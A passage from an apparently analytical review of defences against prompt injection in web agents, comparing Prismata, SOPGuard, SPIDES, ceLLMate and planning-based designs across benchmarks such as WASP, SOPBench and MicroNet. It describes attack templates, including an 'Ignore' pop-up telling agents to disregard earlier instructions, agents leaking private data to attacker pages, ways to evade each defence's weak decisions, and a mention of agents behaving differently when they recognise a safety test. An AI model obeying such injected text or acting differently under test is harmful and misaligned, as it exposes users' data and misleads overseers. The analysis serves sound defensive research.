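Foerster and colleagues have little evidence from the live web. OSWorld has 46 Chrome tasks, some of them on public sites such as drugs.com. With UI-TARS reading the screen, the defended agent completed ten of the 46 within three attempts. One task starts on drugs.com and asks for the natural products database. The link is several menus deep, and the planner tended to leave the site and search elsewhere, so the researchers expanded its instructions with general advice about exploring a site.

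Choudhary and colleagues' test covers many more web tasks and favours Villa and Tan's view. The planned agent completed about a quarter as many tasks as the ordinary one. They were testing a rival to their own design, though, and used GPT-5 as its planner throughout, while the ordinary agents ran on newer models such as Claude Opus 5. A stronger planner might have done better, but probably not enough to close such a large gap.

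Their own system, Secure-CUA, suggests a cause for the gap. It hides reviews, advertisements and other untrusted regions from the planner but shows it the rest of the page, and it writes a short program for one action at a time. It completed 53.6 percent of the same tasks, close to the ordinary agent's 55.1 percent. The planner therefore seems to need the site's own menus and buttons far more than it needs text written by third parties. This result depends on hand-written rules for each site that mark which regions are untrusted, and the task tests contained no attacks.

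Baya uses a different method to let the model plan without seeing the page. Before any user arrives, the researchers build a documented set of operations for the site. They start with the site's existing APIs and write their own wrappers for functions available only through the user interface. A model then writes a program for the user's task and tests it against simulated responses. If the program fails on the real site, the model can repair it using a restricted error report, but it never receives the site's content.

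An ordinary agent that could use both the browser and site interfaces completed 66.7 percent of the tasks, so the extra tools account for part of Baya's lead. Testing and repair probably account for some of the rest. The result shows at least that planning in advance need not reduce task completion when the planner has suitable tools. But it takes longer. Baya averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the browser-only agent.

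Building the operations takes considerable work. The test shop's official documentation, for example, describes product options as optional, but an order for clothing fails unless it specifies a size and colour. The program therefore has to look up the available options before it adds anything to the cart. Chow and colleagues wrote such details down by hand and leave automating this to future work. Baya therefore depends on site descriptions much as ceLLMate does, and the agent cannot perform any operation missing from the list.

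Piet and colleagues found that every WebArena task could be planned in advance if complete interfaces existed. A fixed program would be enough for 81 percent of the tasks, and the other 19 percent would also need an isolated model to interpret text, for example to summarise reviews. Raluca Popa, an author of this analysis and of Baya, is also one of Prismata's designers. Baya requires such interfaces, while Prismata is meant for sites that lack them.

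The figure of 100 percent reflects the kind of task WebArena contains. Chow and colleagues point out that no planner could handle a request to find an email from the user's boss and do whatever it says, because the steps are in an email the planner is not allowed to read. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) likewise recommends full plans for highly structured sites and step-by-step checks where the page depends on user-generated content or outside confirmations. None of these studies measures how often people give their agents such tasks on the live web.

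## What the attack tests measure

The Prismata, SOPGuard and SPIDES papers each report that their defence stops all or nearly all of the attacks in a test, but they use different tests and count different events as a successful attack. In Prismata's main test, an attack succeeds when the agent clicks on a planted pop-up. In the WASP benchmark, it succeeds when the attacker reaches a goal such as deleting a project. In SOPBench, the benchmark built alongside SOPGuard, it succeeds when private data appears word for word on the wrong site.

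### Pop-ups on WebArena

Villa and colleagues ran their main test on WebArena, whose websites researchers host on their own machines. The GitLab site runs GitLab's real code. The shop, the Reddit-style forum and the content management site also run on widely used software and contain realistic data. The pages should therefore be structured much like pages on the live web, which matters for a defence that relies on that structure.

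The attacks are pop-ups that imitate advertisements from an outside company. Each contains text related to the user's task and is meant to lead the agent to a malicious site. Villa and colleagues adapted them from earlier research on pop-ups and placed them only where an outsider could realistically add content. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 and completed almost as many tasks. The table gives averages over three runs.

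| Template | What the pop-up presents | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Steps on which Prismata removed or disabled the pop-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | A one-click way to finish the task | 63.9% | 2.1% | 88.4% |
| Completion | A message that the task is finished | 92.5% | 0% | 95.8% |
| Ignore | An instruction to disregard earlier ones | 100% | 0% | 95.1% |

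Across the three templates, the average success rate fell from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. The paper does not state how many tasks each run contained, but the standard deviations between runs were at most two percentage points, far too small to explain the drop.

An attack succeeds in this test as soon as the agent interacts with the injected content, for example by clicking a link or filling in a form. Villa and colleagues justify this on the grounds that attackers still use one-click browser exploits. The definition is reasonable for malicious links, but it means the test mainly measures whether Prismata removed the pop-up. If the agent has no usable identifier for the pop-up, the agent cannot click on it and the attack fails.

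In Eve's attack on Alice, by contrast, the harm comes from the agent clicking the shop's own "Reply" or "Reset password" button. Under the pop-up test's definition, a password reset would not count as a successful attack, because the agent would not have interacted with anything Eve added. The test is therefore weak evidence about the action gate, the component that has to stop Eve. It also does not match Villa and colleagues' own definition of cross-site prompting, because the pop-ups lead to another site instead of misusing the current site's features.

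According to the last column of the table, Prismata left the pop-up usable on 4 to 12 percent of steps, yet the agent hardly ever clicked on it. Villa and colleagues explain that agents sometimes ignore injected content even without a defence. This fits the Shortcut template better than the Ignore template, because without a defence Shortcut failed in about a third of cases and Ignore always succeeded. Another possible explanation is that a defended agent has fewer chances to click, because it encounters the pop-up only occasionally during a task, while an undefended agent encounters it repeatedly.

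### One changed email address

WASP, which Ivan Evtimov and colleagues released in April 2025, comes closer to Eve's attack. It puts malicious instructions in posts and issues on two sites, GitLab and a Reddit-style forum. It has 21 attacker goals across the two sites and two ordinary user tasks for each site. On GitLab, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue or upvote it, and the attacker's 12 goals include deleting a project, stealing an access token and registering an SSH key. An attack succeeds end to end only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

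Villa and colleagues call one of WASP's tasks a direct test of cross-site prompting. The attacker tries to change the email address on the user's account through the site's ordinary account settings, which is very similar to resetting Alice's password. Once the agent has read the instruction, only a defence that restricts the site's own controls can be expected to stop the attack.

The Prismata evaluation ran the 21 attacks in two settings, which probably correspond to WASP's two user tasks. Without Prismata, one attack succeeded in the first setting and none in the second. With Prismata, none succeeded in either. The one success appears to have been the email change. If so, the only end-to-end evidence that Prismata stops this kind of attack is one attack that worked without the defence and failed with it.

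A simple calculation shows how little a result of 0 in 21 can rule out. Suppose that each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding against Prismata and that the attempts are independent. The probability that all 21 fail is

P(no successes) = (1 − *p*)^21

The upper limit for *p* is the value at which a perfect result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^21 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

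By this one-sided 95 percent standard, the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 13 percent. Without Prismata, 1 in 21 attacks succeeded, or 4.8 percent, well below that limit. If Prismata had no effect and the true rate were 4.8 percent, all 21 attacks would still fail about 36 percent of the time.

Combining the two settings gives 42 attempts and lowers the limit to about 7 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, Villa and colleagues would need 299 attempts without a success. Even these figures somewhat overstate the strength of the test, because the 21 attacks have different goals and are not repeated draws from one pool. Some may be almost certain to fail against any agent, while others may work often.

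### When attacks fail without a defence

WASP's attacks also rarely succeed against an undefended agent, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. When Meng and colleagues replicated the benchmark, the attacks succeeded less than 17 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7 percent of the time against the other four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Claude Sonnet). All five models date from early 2025 or before. One attack in 42 succeeded against Villa and colleagues' undefended agent, which ran on a 2026 model.

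Meng and colleagues attribute the low rates to WASP's attack texts, which do not change in response to the agent. As developers train models to resist prompt injection, such texts become less useful for testing anything except that resistance. The end-to-end rate can also be low because an agent accepts the attacker's instruction but fails to carry it out. Deleting a project, for example, takes several correct steps. A more capable agent with the same weakness would be in more danger, although both had scored low on the benchmark.

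A test can show that a defence works only in runs where the attack would otherwise have succeeded. The WASP test of Prismata had one such run, so a defence that did nothing would have scored almost as well. An attack success rate near zero is therefore hard to interpret unless the rate without the defence is much higher. Meng and colleagues concluded that they could not usefully measure ceLLMate's overall effect on attack success with existing benchmarks, so they instead scripted the actions of a fully hijacked agent on GitLab.

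The pop-up test does not have this problem, since GPT-5.4-mini clicked on the pop-ups in most cases. But this high starting rate was measured with only one small model and one family of attacks. With a more cautious agent, Prismata would have had fewer attacks to stop, so the reduction in percentage points would have been smaller even if Prismata had worked equally well.

### SOPBench and the leaks between sites

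Wang and colleagues built SOPBench to measure how often an agent carries private data from one site to another. It has ten categories of source page:

- e-commerce, banking, airlines, insurance and pharmacy
- email, calendar and messages
- human resources (HR) portals and document workspaces

The five kinds of destination are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Together they make 50 pairs. Wang and colleagues generated most of the pages with GPT-5.4 to avoid collecting real private data or posting to real services.

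In each attack run, the user first gives the agent a task that involves private information on a source page. The user then asks it to do something ordinary, such as posting a comment, on a destination page where an attacker has planted text requesting that information. The information is still in the agent's interaction history. In one version of the attack, the researchers wrote the planted text by hand. In the other, one language model repeatedly revised it while a second model scored each attempt.

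The tests covered five browsers and web agents with six language models in total. BrowserOS and two older research systems, SeeAct and VisualWebArena, ran 100 times per pair, or 5,000 times per model and type of attack. Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas had to be operated by hand, so they ran only three times per pair and faced only the handwritten attacks.

Three runs are too few to judge any single pair, but the 150 runs over all pairs are more informative. Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of them, or 66 percent. Comet's rate was between 61 and 67 percent with each of its three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had refused to follow the injected instructions in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's basic test a few months earlier, but that evidently did not mean it would resist more carefully written text.

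BrowserOS's leak rate varied widely with the destination. With GPT-5.4 and handwritten attacks, it leaked data to Reddit in an average of 20 percent of runs, to X in 54 percent and to Google Forms in 98 percent. Google Forms probably works so well because the attacker owns the page and a form is supposed to request information. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the average for X rose to 71 percent.

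With GPT-5.4, optimising the injected text raised BrowserOS's average attack success rate for Reddit from 20 to about 54 percent. The rate for moving data from an HR portal to Reddit, the hardest case for the attacker, rose from 3 to 49 percent, so a benchmark with only the handwritten text would have made that combination look almost safe.

The older systems generally did worse. With GPT-5.4-mini, SeeAct exceeded 80 percent on 32 of the 50 pairs under the handwritten attacks, compared with 21 for BrowserOS, whose system prompt warns the agent about prompt injection. Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages. With GPT-5.4, it leaked to X and GitHub between 40 and 84 percent of the time, so the high rates are not limited to the generated pages.

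A run counts as a violation only if what the agent writes on the destination page exactly matches the data the attacker specified. If the agent paraphrases the user's diagnosis or leaves out one digit of a phone number, the run does not count. The true rate of harmful disclosure may therefore be higher than the violation rate.

### What SOPGuard's zero means

Wang and colleagues report a violation rate of 0.00 for BrowserOS with SOPGuard added, both for these attacks and for the leaks from embedded frames that need no attacker, which had occurred at a rate of 100 percent without it. SOPBench has thousands of runs, so sample size is not the main difficulty.

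The result of zero violations depends on how Wang and colleagues treat the confirmation pop-up. They do not count a write that the user approves as a violation, even though the data then reaches the attacker's page. A violation can therefore be counted only if SOPGuard fails to identify where the data came from.

In effect, the test measures whether SOPGuard intervened, not how much private data would reach attackers in ordinary use, which also depends on how users respond. If users approved 40 percent of the writes SOPGuard paused, as people in Yan's simulation did with unrequested actions, many of the attacks would succeed but the violation rate would still be 0.00.

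The exact-match rule probably also helps SOPGuard, because a verbatim copy of private data should be the easiest leak to trace. A loose summary is harder to trace, and if SOPGuard missed one, the benchmark would not count it as a leak.

Wang and colleagues also used the benchmark's pages to test five model-based detectors, which look for injected instructions and would make it unnecessary to track data. They gave each detector 100 contaminated and 100 clean pages per destination. WebSentinel missed at most 1 percent of the contaminated pages but raised false alarms on 6 to 44 percent of the clean ones. WARD missed at most 2 percent and raised false alarms on 26 to 47 percent. BrowseSafe missed 41 to 64 percent of the attacks. PromptArmor missed 18 percent of the attacks on Discord and none elsewhere, but raised false alarms on 12 to 44 percent of the clean pages. DataSentinel missed every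 attack on X and Discord. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the five can reliably tell whether a page contains an injection.

A detector that flagged every page would prevent all attacks but make the browser useless, so a detector's success rate against attacks has to be read together with its false alarms. The comparison is slightly uneven because the clean pages came from the real web, while most of SOPBench's own pages are generated, and some detectors may have reacted to that difference.

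### MicroNet and the newer benchmarks

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed network of 28 interlinked websites with 470 pages. It includes a shop, a social network and a search engine, and has 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In half of the attacks, the attacker wants the agent to take an unauthorised action, and in the other half, wants private data to reach someone who is not allowed to read it. Twenty-six attacks stay on one site and 30 cross between sites.

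The attacker's content comes from a hostile website in 11 attacks, from posts on a trusted site in 29 and from an embedded frame in 16. Fifty attacks use injected instructions. The other six use only false data to mislead the agent about something the task depends on. An attack succeeds when the agent's completed actions and the resulting state of the websites satisfy the attacker's goal.

The researchers ran each attack five times with each of five models: the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The attacks succeeded in about 58 to 96 percent of runs without a defence, depending on the model, and in none with SPIDES. The rates without a defence are high because, once injected instructions reach the main model, the test software carries out the attacker's actions instead of letting the model choose what to do. These rates are therefore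 not estimates of how easily each model can be fooled.

Some attacks failed even without a defence, particularly with Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps because the agent did not always reach the planted text. The provider's safety classifiers stopped Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 during some ordinary tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages, and may have stopped some attack runs too.

As with SOPGuard, the zero depends partly on approvals, but Zverev and colleagues simulate a user who denies every request that the attacker has influenced. For injected instructions, the test software denies any request from SPIDES to approve an action the attacker planned. For false data, GPT-5.6 Sol judges whether the attacker influenced the request. An attack that ends in an approval request therefore counts as blocked, and the results do not separate these attacks from those that SPIDES stopped without involving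 the user.

Zverev and colleagues ran other defences on the same attacks, including Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), which hides content that a site marks as written by users and gives the agent only restricted answers about it, such as a number. UCM stopped all the injected instructions, but between 43 and 63 percent of the false-data attacks succeeded. Because only six of the 56 attacks use false data, the overall attack success rate was 4.6 to 6.8 percent. With an equal number of each kind, it would have been about 22 to 32 percent. When the researchers modified UCM to keep the answers hidden, it blocked every attack, as SPIDES did.

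The mix of attacks is one reason they built a new benchmark. They compare MicroNet with four others:

- WASP contains no tasks in which the agent's choice of action depends on private or untrusted data, and no false-data attacks.
- SOPBench covers only leaks between sites, with no unauthorised actions and no attacks within one site.
- WARP, published in 2026, covers unauthorised actions within one site but not the theft of private data. Its authors are concerned with agents that recognise a safety test and may behave differently in it.
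- DoomArena, published in 2025, has tasks of both kinds, but in its browser tests an attack succeeds when the agent goes to the attacker's site, whether or not it gives anything away.

By this comparison, MicroNet is the broadest of the five. However, the team that designed SPIDES also built MicroNet and chose the categories, and MicroNet's sites are simulations. STEER-Bench, which Zingrillo and colleagues built for attacks on plans made in advance, covers a different weakness and is not among the four.

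### The results side by side

The table brings together the results with and without each defence.

| Defence and test sites | Attack | What counts as success | Trials | Without the defence | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prismata, WebArena | Three kinds of pop-up | The agent interacts with the pop-up | Three runs per kind, with an unstated number of tasks | 63.9–100%, average 85.5% | 0–2.1%, average 0.7% |
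| Prismata, WASP | Instructions in posts and issues | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | 21 in each of two settings | 1 in 21 and 0 in 21 | 0 in 21 and 0 in 21 |
| SOPGuard, SOPBench | Handwritten text on the destination page | The agent writes the exact data there without the user's approval | 100 per pair of categories for each model | 20% (Reddit) to 98% (Google Forms), using BrowserOS and GPT-5.4 | 0.00 |
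| SPIDES, MicroNet | Injected instructions and false data | The actions and the state of the sites satisfy the attacker's goal | 56 attacks, five times per model | About 58–96% | 0% |

The results in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the defences. Some tests count a click on a pop-up as a successful attack, while others require a changed email address, which is much harder to achieve, so an attack that succeeds in one row could fail in another. The agents also differ. Prismata's tests use GPT-5.4-mini, while MicroNet's use test software that obeys the attacker. The zeros for SOPGuard and SPIDES include attacks that a real user might have approved.

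SOPGuard has a violation rate of zero on SOPBench, but when Zverev and colleagues ran it on MicroNet, between 53 and 73 percent of the attacks succeeded. The results are compatible because only 17 of MicroNet's 56 attacks try to move private data between sites, which is what SOPGuard checks for. Most of the others stay within one site or make the agent take an action, and SOPGuard was not designed to stop those.

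Defences that have run on MicroNet can be compared more fairly because they faced the same attacks with the same models. ceLLMate and Prismata have not run on it. The researchers also gave SPIDES and UCM correct labels for the parts of each page. On the live web, sites would have to supply these labels.

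## Whether the protections hold when the attacker knows the defence

A defence can stop every attack in a benchmark and still fail against an attacker who has read the paper describing it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and targets the part most likely to fail. The researchers state the limits on the attacker, such as the number of attempts, the amount of computing power or the hours of human work.

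The attacker's budget matters because a failed attack can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacker gave up early. The success rate is 0 percent whether the attacker fails after three revisions or after 10,000.

Repetition also changes what a low success rate means. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

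P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can easily make that many attempts, since thousands of agents may read a single malicious review.

### Twelve defences that failed

The best-known argument for adaptive tests, in which attacks are designed around the defence being tested, is *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

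The 12 defences were of four kinds. Some worded the prompt more carefully, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others trained the model to resist injections, filtered its input with a detector, or used a hidden check to detect whether an injection had taken control. Nasr and colleagues attacked them with human testers and with automated methods that scored each attempt and improved on it.

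All four kinds of defence depend on how a model reacts to text, so the attacker only has to find wording that produces a different reaction. Meng and colleagues compare this to earlier work on image recognition, where attackers kept defeating defences built into the model. They designed ceLLMate to avoid this problem by enforcing its rules outside the model.

Villa and Tan cite a warning from Nasr and colleagues that a defence is exposed to the same attacks if it works out its rules by reading the page. The warning also applies to some confinement designs. Villa and Tan's own system, Prismata, has to read the page, so it restricts how much of the page each labelling decision can use.

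### Which decisions an attacker can still influence

None of the 12 defences was a confinement design, so their failure rates do not apply to ceLLMate or SPIDES. A filter that compares a web request with a table of permissions does not interpret Eve's review, so the review's wording cannot change which requests the filter allows. But every confinement design leaves at least one decision to a model or a person, and an adaptive test should target that decision.

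| Design | Decision to target | Can Eve's text reach whoever decides? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ceLLMate | Which policies the task needs | No, the model receives only the task and the policy descriptions |
| Prismata | How to label each part of the page | Yes, if her text is on the path to the control |
| SOPGuard | Which sites a piece of text came from | Yes, the model works from a record of everything the agent has read |
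| SPIDES | Whether to approve an action | Indirectly, through the action that the user has to judge |
| Plans made in advance | Which planned branch to take | Yes, a model reads the page or screen to choose |

An attacker cannot influence which policies ceLLMate chooses, but can benefit when it chooses one that is too permissive. If the model choosing the policies grants unnecessary permissions for one task in 100, a malicious review that many agents read will eventually reach an agent with too much access.

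SPIDES uses ordinary code to combine labels, so the attacker has no model to manipulate at that step. A test of SPIDES would instead have to include websites with incomplete labels and users who sometimes approve the wrong action.

For plans made in advance, STEER-Bench already targets the right decision.

### The case for a detector as one layer

Model-level defences can still be useful alongside confinement. They can work on a website that has published no sitemap or labels, and they may catch harmful actions that a policy permits. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a review, the policy may permit the reply, and the model's refusal may be the only thing that keeps the user's card number out of it.

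The designers of confinement systems make similar arguments. Meng and colleagues describe ceLLMate as an addition to model-level defences. Villa and Tan rely on the model's judgement to handle fake reviews that only influence a purchase, since reading reviews is part of the task.

*BrowseSafe* (2025) applies this idea to browsers. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, several of them from Perplexity, built a detector for injected instructions in web pages and recommend combining it with protections in the browser's architecture.

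BrowseSafe was one of the five detectors that Wang and colleagues tested on SOPBench's pages. The table breaks its results down by destination.

| Destination | Injected pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 53% | 7% |
| Discord | 36% | 23% |
| GitHub | 59% | 39% |
| Reddit | 39% | 35% |
| Google Forms | 37% | 37% |

On X, the detector would stop about half of these attacks with few false alarms, which is useful if another defence handles the rest. On Google Forms, it flagged clean pages as often as injected ones, so its warnings could not be used to tell them apart.

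These attacks were also not adapted to BrowseSafe. SOPBench's planted text is meant to persuade a browsing agent, and an attacker who knew about the detector would revise the text to evade it as well. Even without revision, an attacker who made five independent attempts, each facing the detection rate for X, would get at least one past the detector about 96 percent of the time.

An adaptive attacker looks for text that defeats both layers of a defence, so the layers' failure rates cannot simply be multiplied. If a detector misses half of all attacks and a confinement system fails in one case in 100, the combined rate is one in 200 only if the two failures are unrelated.

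A detector can still make an attack riskier, because each failed attempt may alert the browser's maker or the website. The website can then remove Eve's review and close her account. This benefit doesn't appear in a test that measures only whether one page gets through.

### ceLLMate and the 12 scripted attacks

To test ceLLMate against a stronger attacker than the WASP benchmark provides, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 browser scripts, one for each of the benchmark's attacker goals on GitLab.

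The scripts carried out the steps of each attack directly, as a completely hijacked agent would. For the benchmark's two user tasks, ceLLMate granted permission only to read and write issues, and it blocked all 12 attacks.

This is strong evidence that the filter works as designed. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive an injection is or on which model runs the agent, since no injected text could make an agent follow the attacker's instructions more reliably than a script does. It also avoids WASP's problem of attacks that fail even when no defence is in place.

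However, all 12 goals required an action that the policy already prohibited. Under ceLLMate's rules, such actions are blocked if the policy is right and the sitemap lists the relevant requests. The test checks whether the software follows those rules, so it could have exposed a programming error or a gap in the sitemap, but not a harmful action that the policy allows.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why they used only the GitLab goals. WASP's other nine goals are on a Reddit-style forum and mostly involve phishing or harassment through comments. The filter cannot block those if the user's task requires the agent to comment.

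The scripts also weren't adapted to get around the filter. An attacker with full control of the agent could try requests missing from the sitemap, or use the WebSocket channel, which ceLLMate does not cover. None of the 12 scripts succeeded, but a hijacked agent might still reach the same goals another way.

The test of policy selection was also easy, because it used only two clearly worded tasks. A harder test could start from the 209 tasks in the researchers' own policy benchmark, where the three models chose the wrong policies for between two and eight tasks. Running a hijacked agent under each mistaken set of policies would show how often these errors help an attacker.

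### Prismata's adaptive pop-ups

Villa and Tan include an adaptive attacker in their threat model. They report testing adaptive versions of their three pop-up templates on 20 tasks. The table compares the adaptive versions with the fixed ones from the main experiment.

| Template | Fixed version, no defence | Adaptive version, no defence | Adaptive version, with Prismata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
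| Shortcut | 63.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Completion | 92.5% | 65% | 0% |
| Ignore | 100% | 85% | 0% |

The attacks succeeded in the equivalent of 50 of 60 runs on the undefended agent and never succeeded with Prismata. This is much better evidence than the WASP test provides, because only one attack in that test worked without the defence.

The July 2026 text does not explain how the attacks adapted, including what the attacker knew, what feedback it received, how many rounds it had or how the pop-ups changed. The attacks may have targeted Prismata's labels or may have been better at attracting the agent's clicks, which is a different problem.

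Without a defence, the adaptive Completion and Ignore attacks succeeded less often than the fixed versions. The attacker may have rewritten them to mislead the labeller and made them less persuasive to the agent. But the smaller set of tasks could also explain the difference, so these rates do not settle whether the attacks were rewritten that way.

The sample is also small. With no successes in 20 attempts per template, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on each template's true success rate is about 14 percent. Pooling all 60 attempts would lower the bound to about 5 percent, but that assumes the attempts were independent, and the same tasks probably appear under all three templates.

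A pop-up tests one of Prismata's difficult decisions. Its link contains the attacker's own words, which the action gate reads when deciding whether the link suits the task. Prismata therefore depends on the labeller to recognise the pop-up as outside content before reaching those words. The difficulty depends on the surrounding page, and the paper does not specify whether a clear warning cue appeared before the attacker's words.

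An adaptive test should concentrate on places without such a cue, which Villa and Tan themselves say are unprotected. Researchers could recreate the pages where the survey found such places, revise the third-party text repeatedly and count how often both the gate and the labeller grant too much access. They would not need a browsing agent, because the labels alone would show whether the defence had failed.

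Prismata uses commercially available and open-source models, so a real attacker who knew or guessed its instructions could likewise try many versions of a review privately before posting one. A published test with a small budget may therefore underestimate how many versions an attacker can try.

Villa and Tan built an evaluation framework that could support tests of attacks that adapt to the defence. Each attack is a separate module that runs at every step, can change the page and has its own success criterion. A module could use the same interface to revise its text in response to Prismata's decisions.

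### Attacks optimised against the unprotected browser

SOPBench includes attacks that were refined through feedback, but from browsers without SOPGuard. For each version of the planted text, Wang and colleagues had the agent work on the page with private data and then visit the attacker's page. One language model scored the attempt and explained why it succeeded or failed, and another used this feedback to revise the text.

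The process generally found text that made agents copy private data more often, but it ran without SOPGuard, so it wasn't selecting for text that would also deceive the defence.

Optimising the attack text did not always make it more effective against the unprotected browser. With VisualWebArena running on OpenAI's o3, the average leak rate to Discord was 95 percent with handwritten text and 86 percent with optimised text. An attacker with both versions would use the more effective one, so the optimised rates are not an upper limit.

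SOPGuard is most exposed when it traces where a piece of text came from, because the agent's own model does the tracing, using a database that can include the attacker's planted text.

An attacker would want the model to leave the private source out of its answer, so that SOPGuard shows no warning. The model might not report the source correctly, because it would already have followed the attacker's instruction to copy the private data.

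The accuracy scores for this step do not resolve that doubt, because they cover only mistakes made without an attacker's influence. A model can be accurate on ordinary pages and still omit a source when a page is written to make it do so.

Wang and colleagues separately test SOPGuard against adaptive attacks, which they build on the benchmark's planted-text attacks. Such a test covers the weak point only if the planted text targets the tracing step as well as the agent. The test should also count paraphrased or partial disclosures, which SOPBench's usual measure leaves out.

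### SPIDES and the model that always obeys

For SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues instead assume an attacker who dictates the output of any model that has received untrusted content. They call this attacker a Byzantine adversary, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way.

In the 50 attacks with injected instructions, the test software carries out a fixed series of browser actions for the attacker, so, as with ceLLMate's scripts, optimising the injected text could not make the model more likely to follow it.

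The researchers did not adapt the actions to SPIDES. They wrote one series of actions for each attack, whereas a real attacker would study SPIDES's rules and search for a series they allow. A result of zero therefore applies only to the series tested. The broader claim that no series can work without the user's approval rests on the design.

Ordinary code enforces that design, but the design depends on assumptions that an adaptive attacker would examine. One is that a website does nothing important when the agent fills in a field. In the test with the recovery email address, SPIDES let the hijacked agent type the address into the public profile and prevented the leak only by refusing the click on "Save changes". If a site published changes automatically as the agent typed, refusing that click would not prevent the leak.

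An attacker can also target the user. The isolated model may report its answer to the user, so an attacker who controls that answer can give the user a misleading explanation shortly before an approval request. The test doesn't measure this effect because its simulated user always denies the actions the attacker chose.

The other six attacks use false data and are closer to ordinary tests. Zverev and colleagues could not prepare the isolated model's response in advance, because the agent writes its questions during the task, so they supplied fixed false data and let the models respond normally. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded in 40 to 80 percent of runs, depending on the model. SPIDES stopped them all, but the researchers did not revise the data to make the attacks more effective.

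### Tests by other teams

The team that designed a defence may test for the failures it expected and miss others. Tests by outsiders help, although outsiders do not necessarily adapt their attacks to the defence.

Zverev and colleagues ran one such test of SOPGuard on MicroNet. It included many attacks that SOPGuard does not claim to stop, but the result still indicates how much protection a user would get. With Claude Sonnet 5, an average of 41 of the 56 attacks succeeded. Since only 28 attacks aim at an unauthorised action, at least 13 of the successes, on average, disclosed private data.

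Some of these leaks stayed within one site, where SOPGuard does not intervene. The published breakdown separates injected instructions from false data but doesn't show how many of SOPGuard's failures involved data moving between sites, so readers can't tell whether SOPGuard ever traced a source incorrectly. The attacks followed a fixed plan and were not designed to mislead the tracing step.

The same experiment showed that UCM was vulnerable to false data. That test was less independent because Egor Zverev co-authored both UCM and SPIDES.

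Choudhary and colleagues attacked Foerster and colleagues' agent, which plans in advance, and it downvoted the wrong post. This was a test of planning in advance by people outside the team that developed the agent, although Choudhary and colleagues too were presenting a rival system.

The attack results described above for ceLLMate and Prismata all come from their own designers. The ceLLMate, SOPGuard and SPIDES teams have released their code, so outsiders can at least examine those defences directly.

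Such tests need an attacker that can revise its attempts on many websites. Meng and colleagues called for a benchmark of this kind but left it to future work. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptive tool that uses AI agents to attack web agents. Villa and Tan cite it as evidence that attacks on web agents are practical, but their evaluation uses pop-ups and WASP instead. Researchers testing a confinement system with a tool like MUZZLE would have to keep the defence on while the attacker learns and give the attacker feedback on the decisions it needs to change.

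## The harm left inside permitted actions, and the cost in completed tasks

A confinement system can err by allowing an action that an attacker can misuse or by blocking one that the user needs. If Alice's agent has permission to reply to reviews, Eve can misuse the reply box, but without that permission the agent can't thank a reviewer when Alice asks it to.

A little notation shows how the two mistakes are linked. Let *T* be the actions a task needs, *P* the actions the defence permits and *A* the actions an attacker could use. Then:

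- Misuse that remains possible: *A* ∩ *P*
- Legitimate work that the defence stops: *T* \ *P*

Adding actions to *P* can only enlarge the first set, and removing them can only enlarge the second. Even the perfect choice, *P* = *T*, still permits *A* ∩ *T*, the actions that Alice's task and Eve's attack both require. Better models can make fewer mistakes in choosing *P*, but they can't remove this overlap.

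### Comments and reviews

When a task involves writing, many of the actions it needs are also useful to an attacker. ceLLMate doesn't check the content of comments it permits, so Meng and colleagues left WASP's Reddit goals out of their test.

Meng and colleagues reply that every permission-based system has this limit. They suggest finer policies, checks inside the application, or other defences. A finer policy could work for one GitLab task in their test, where the user dictates the comment word for word. ceLLMate can attach conditions to the values in a request, so a developer could write a policy that allows only that text. This fails if Alice asks for a friendly reply in the agent's own words, because there is no fixed text to compare the reply with.

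If the policy allows a harmful comment, another layer has to stop it. The website's spam filter can block the comment, or the agent's model can refuse to write it. SOPGuard would pause the comment if it contained text from another site. Zverev and colleagues criticise ceLLMate for not tracking whether untrusted content influenced a request that the policy allows. SPIDES tracks this and would ask the user to approve the comment, but the user would still have to judge what it says.

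Fake reviews are harder to deal with, because Alice's agent has to read reviews and Eve can write one praising a bow tie she sells. Villa and Tan leave such reviews to the judgement of the agent's model. They also regard them as a problem for the platform's moderators that existed long before web agents. Their experiments don't measure how often a fake review changes what an agent buys.

Asking Alice for approval does little here, because a request to add a bow tie to the cart looks exactly like the task she set. A spending limit in ceLLMate would cap her loss but would not help her get a better tie.

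Villa and Tan also expect some tasks to need every kind of content on a page and full use of its controls, which would leave Prismata with almost nothing to remove or disable. They suggest that future systems hand the untrusted part of such a task to an isolated agent, much as Fides passes text to an isolated model.

### Images and WebSockets

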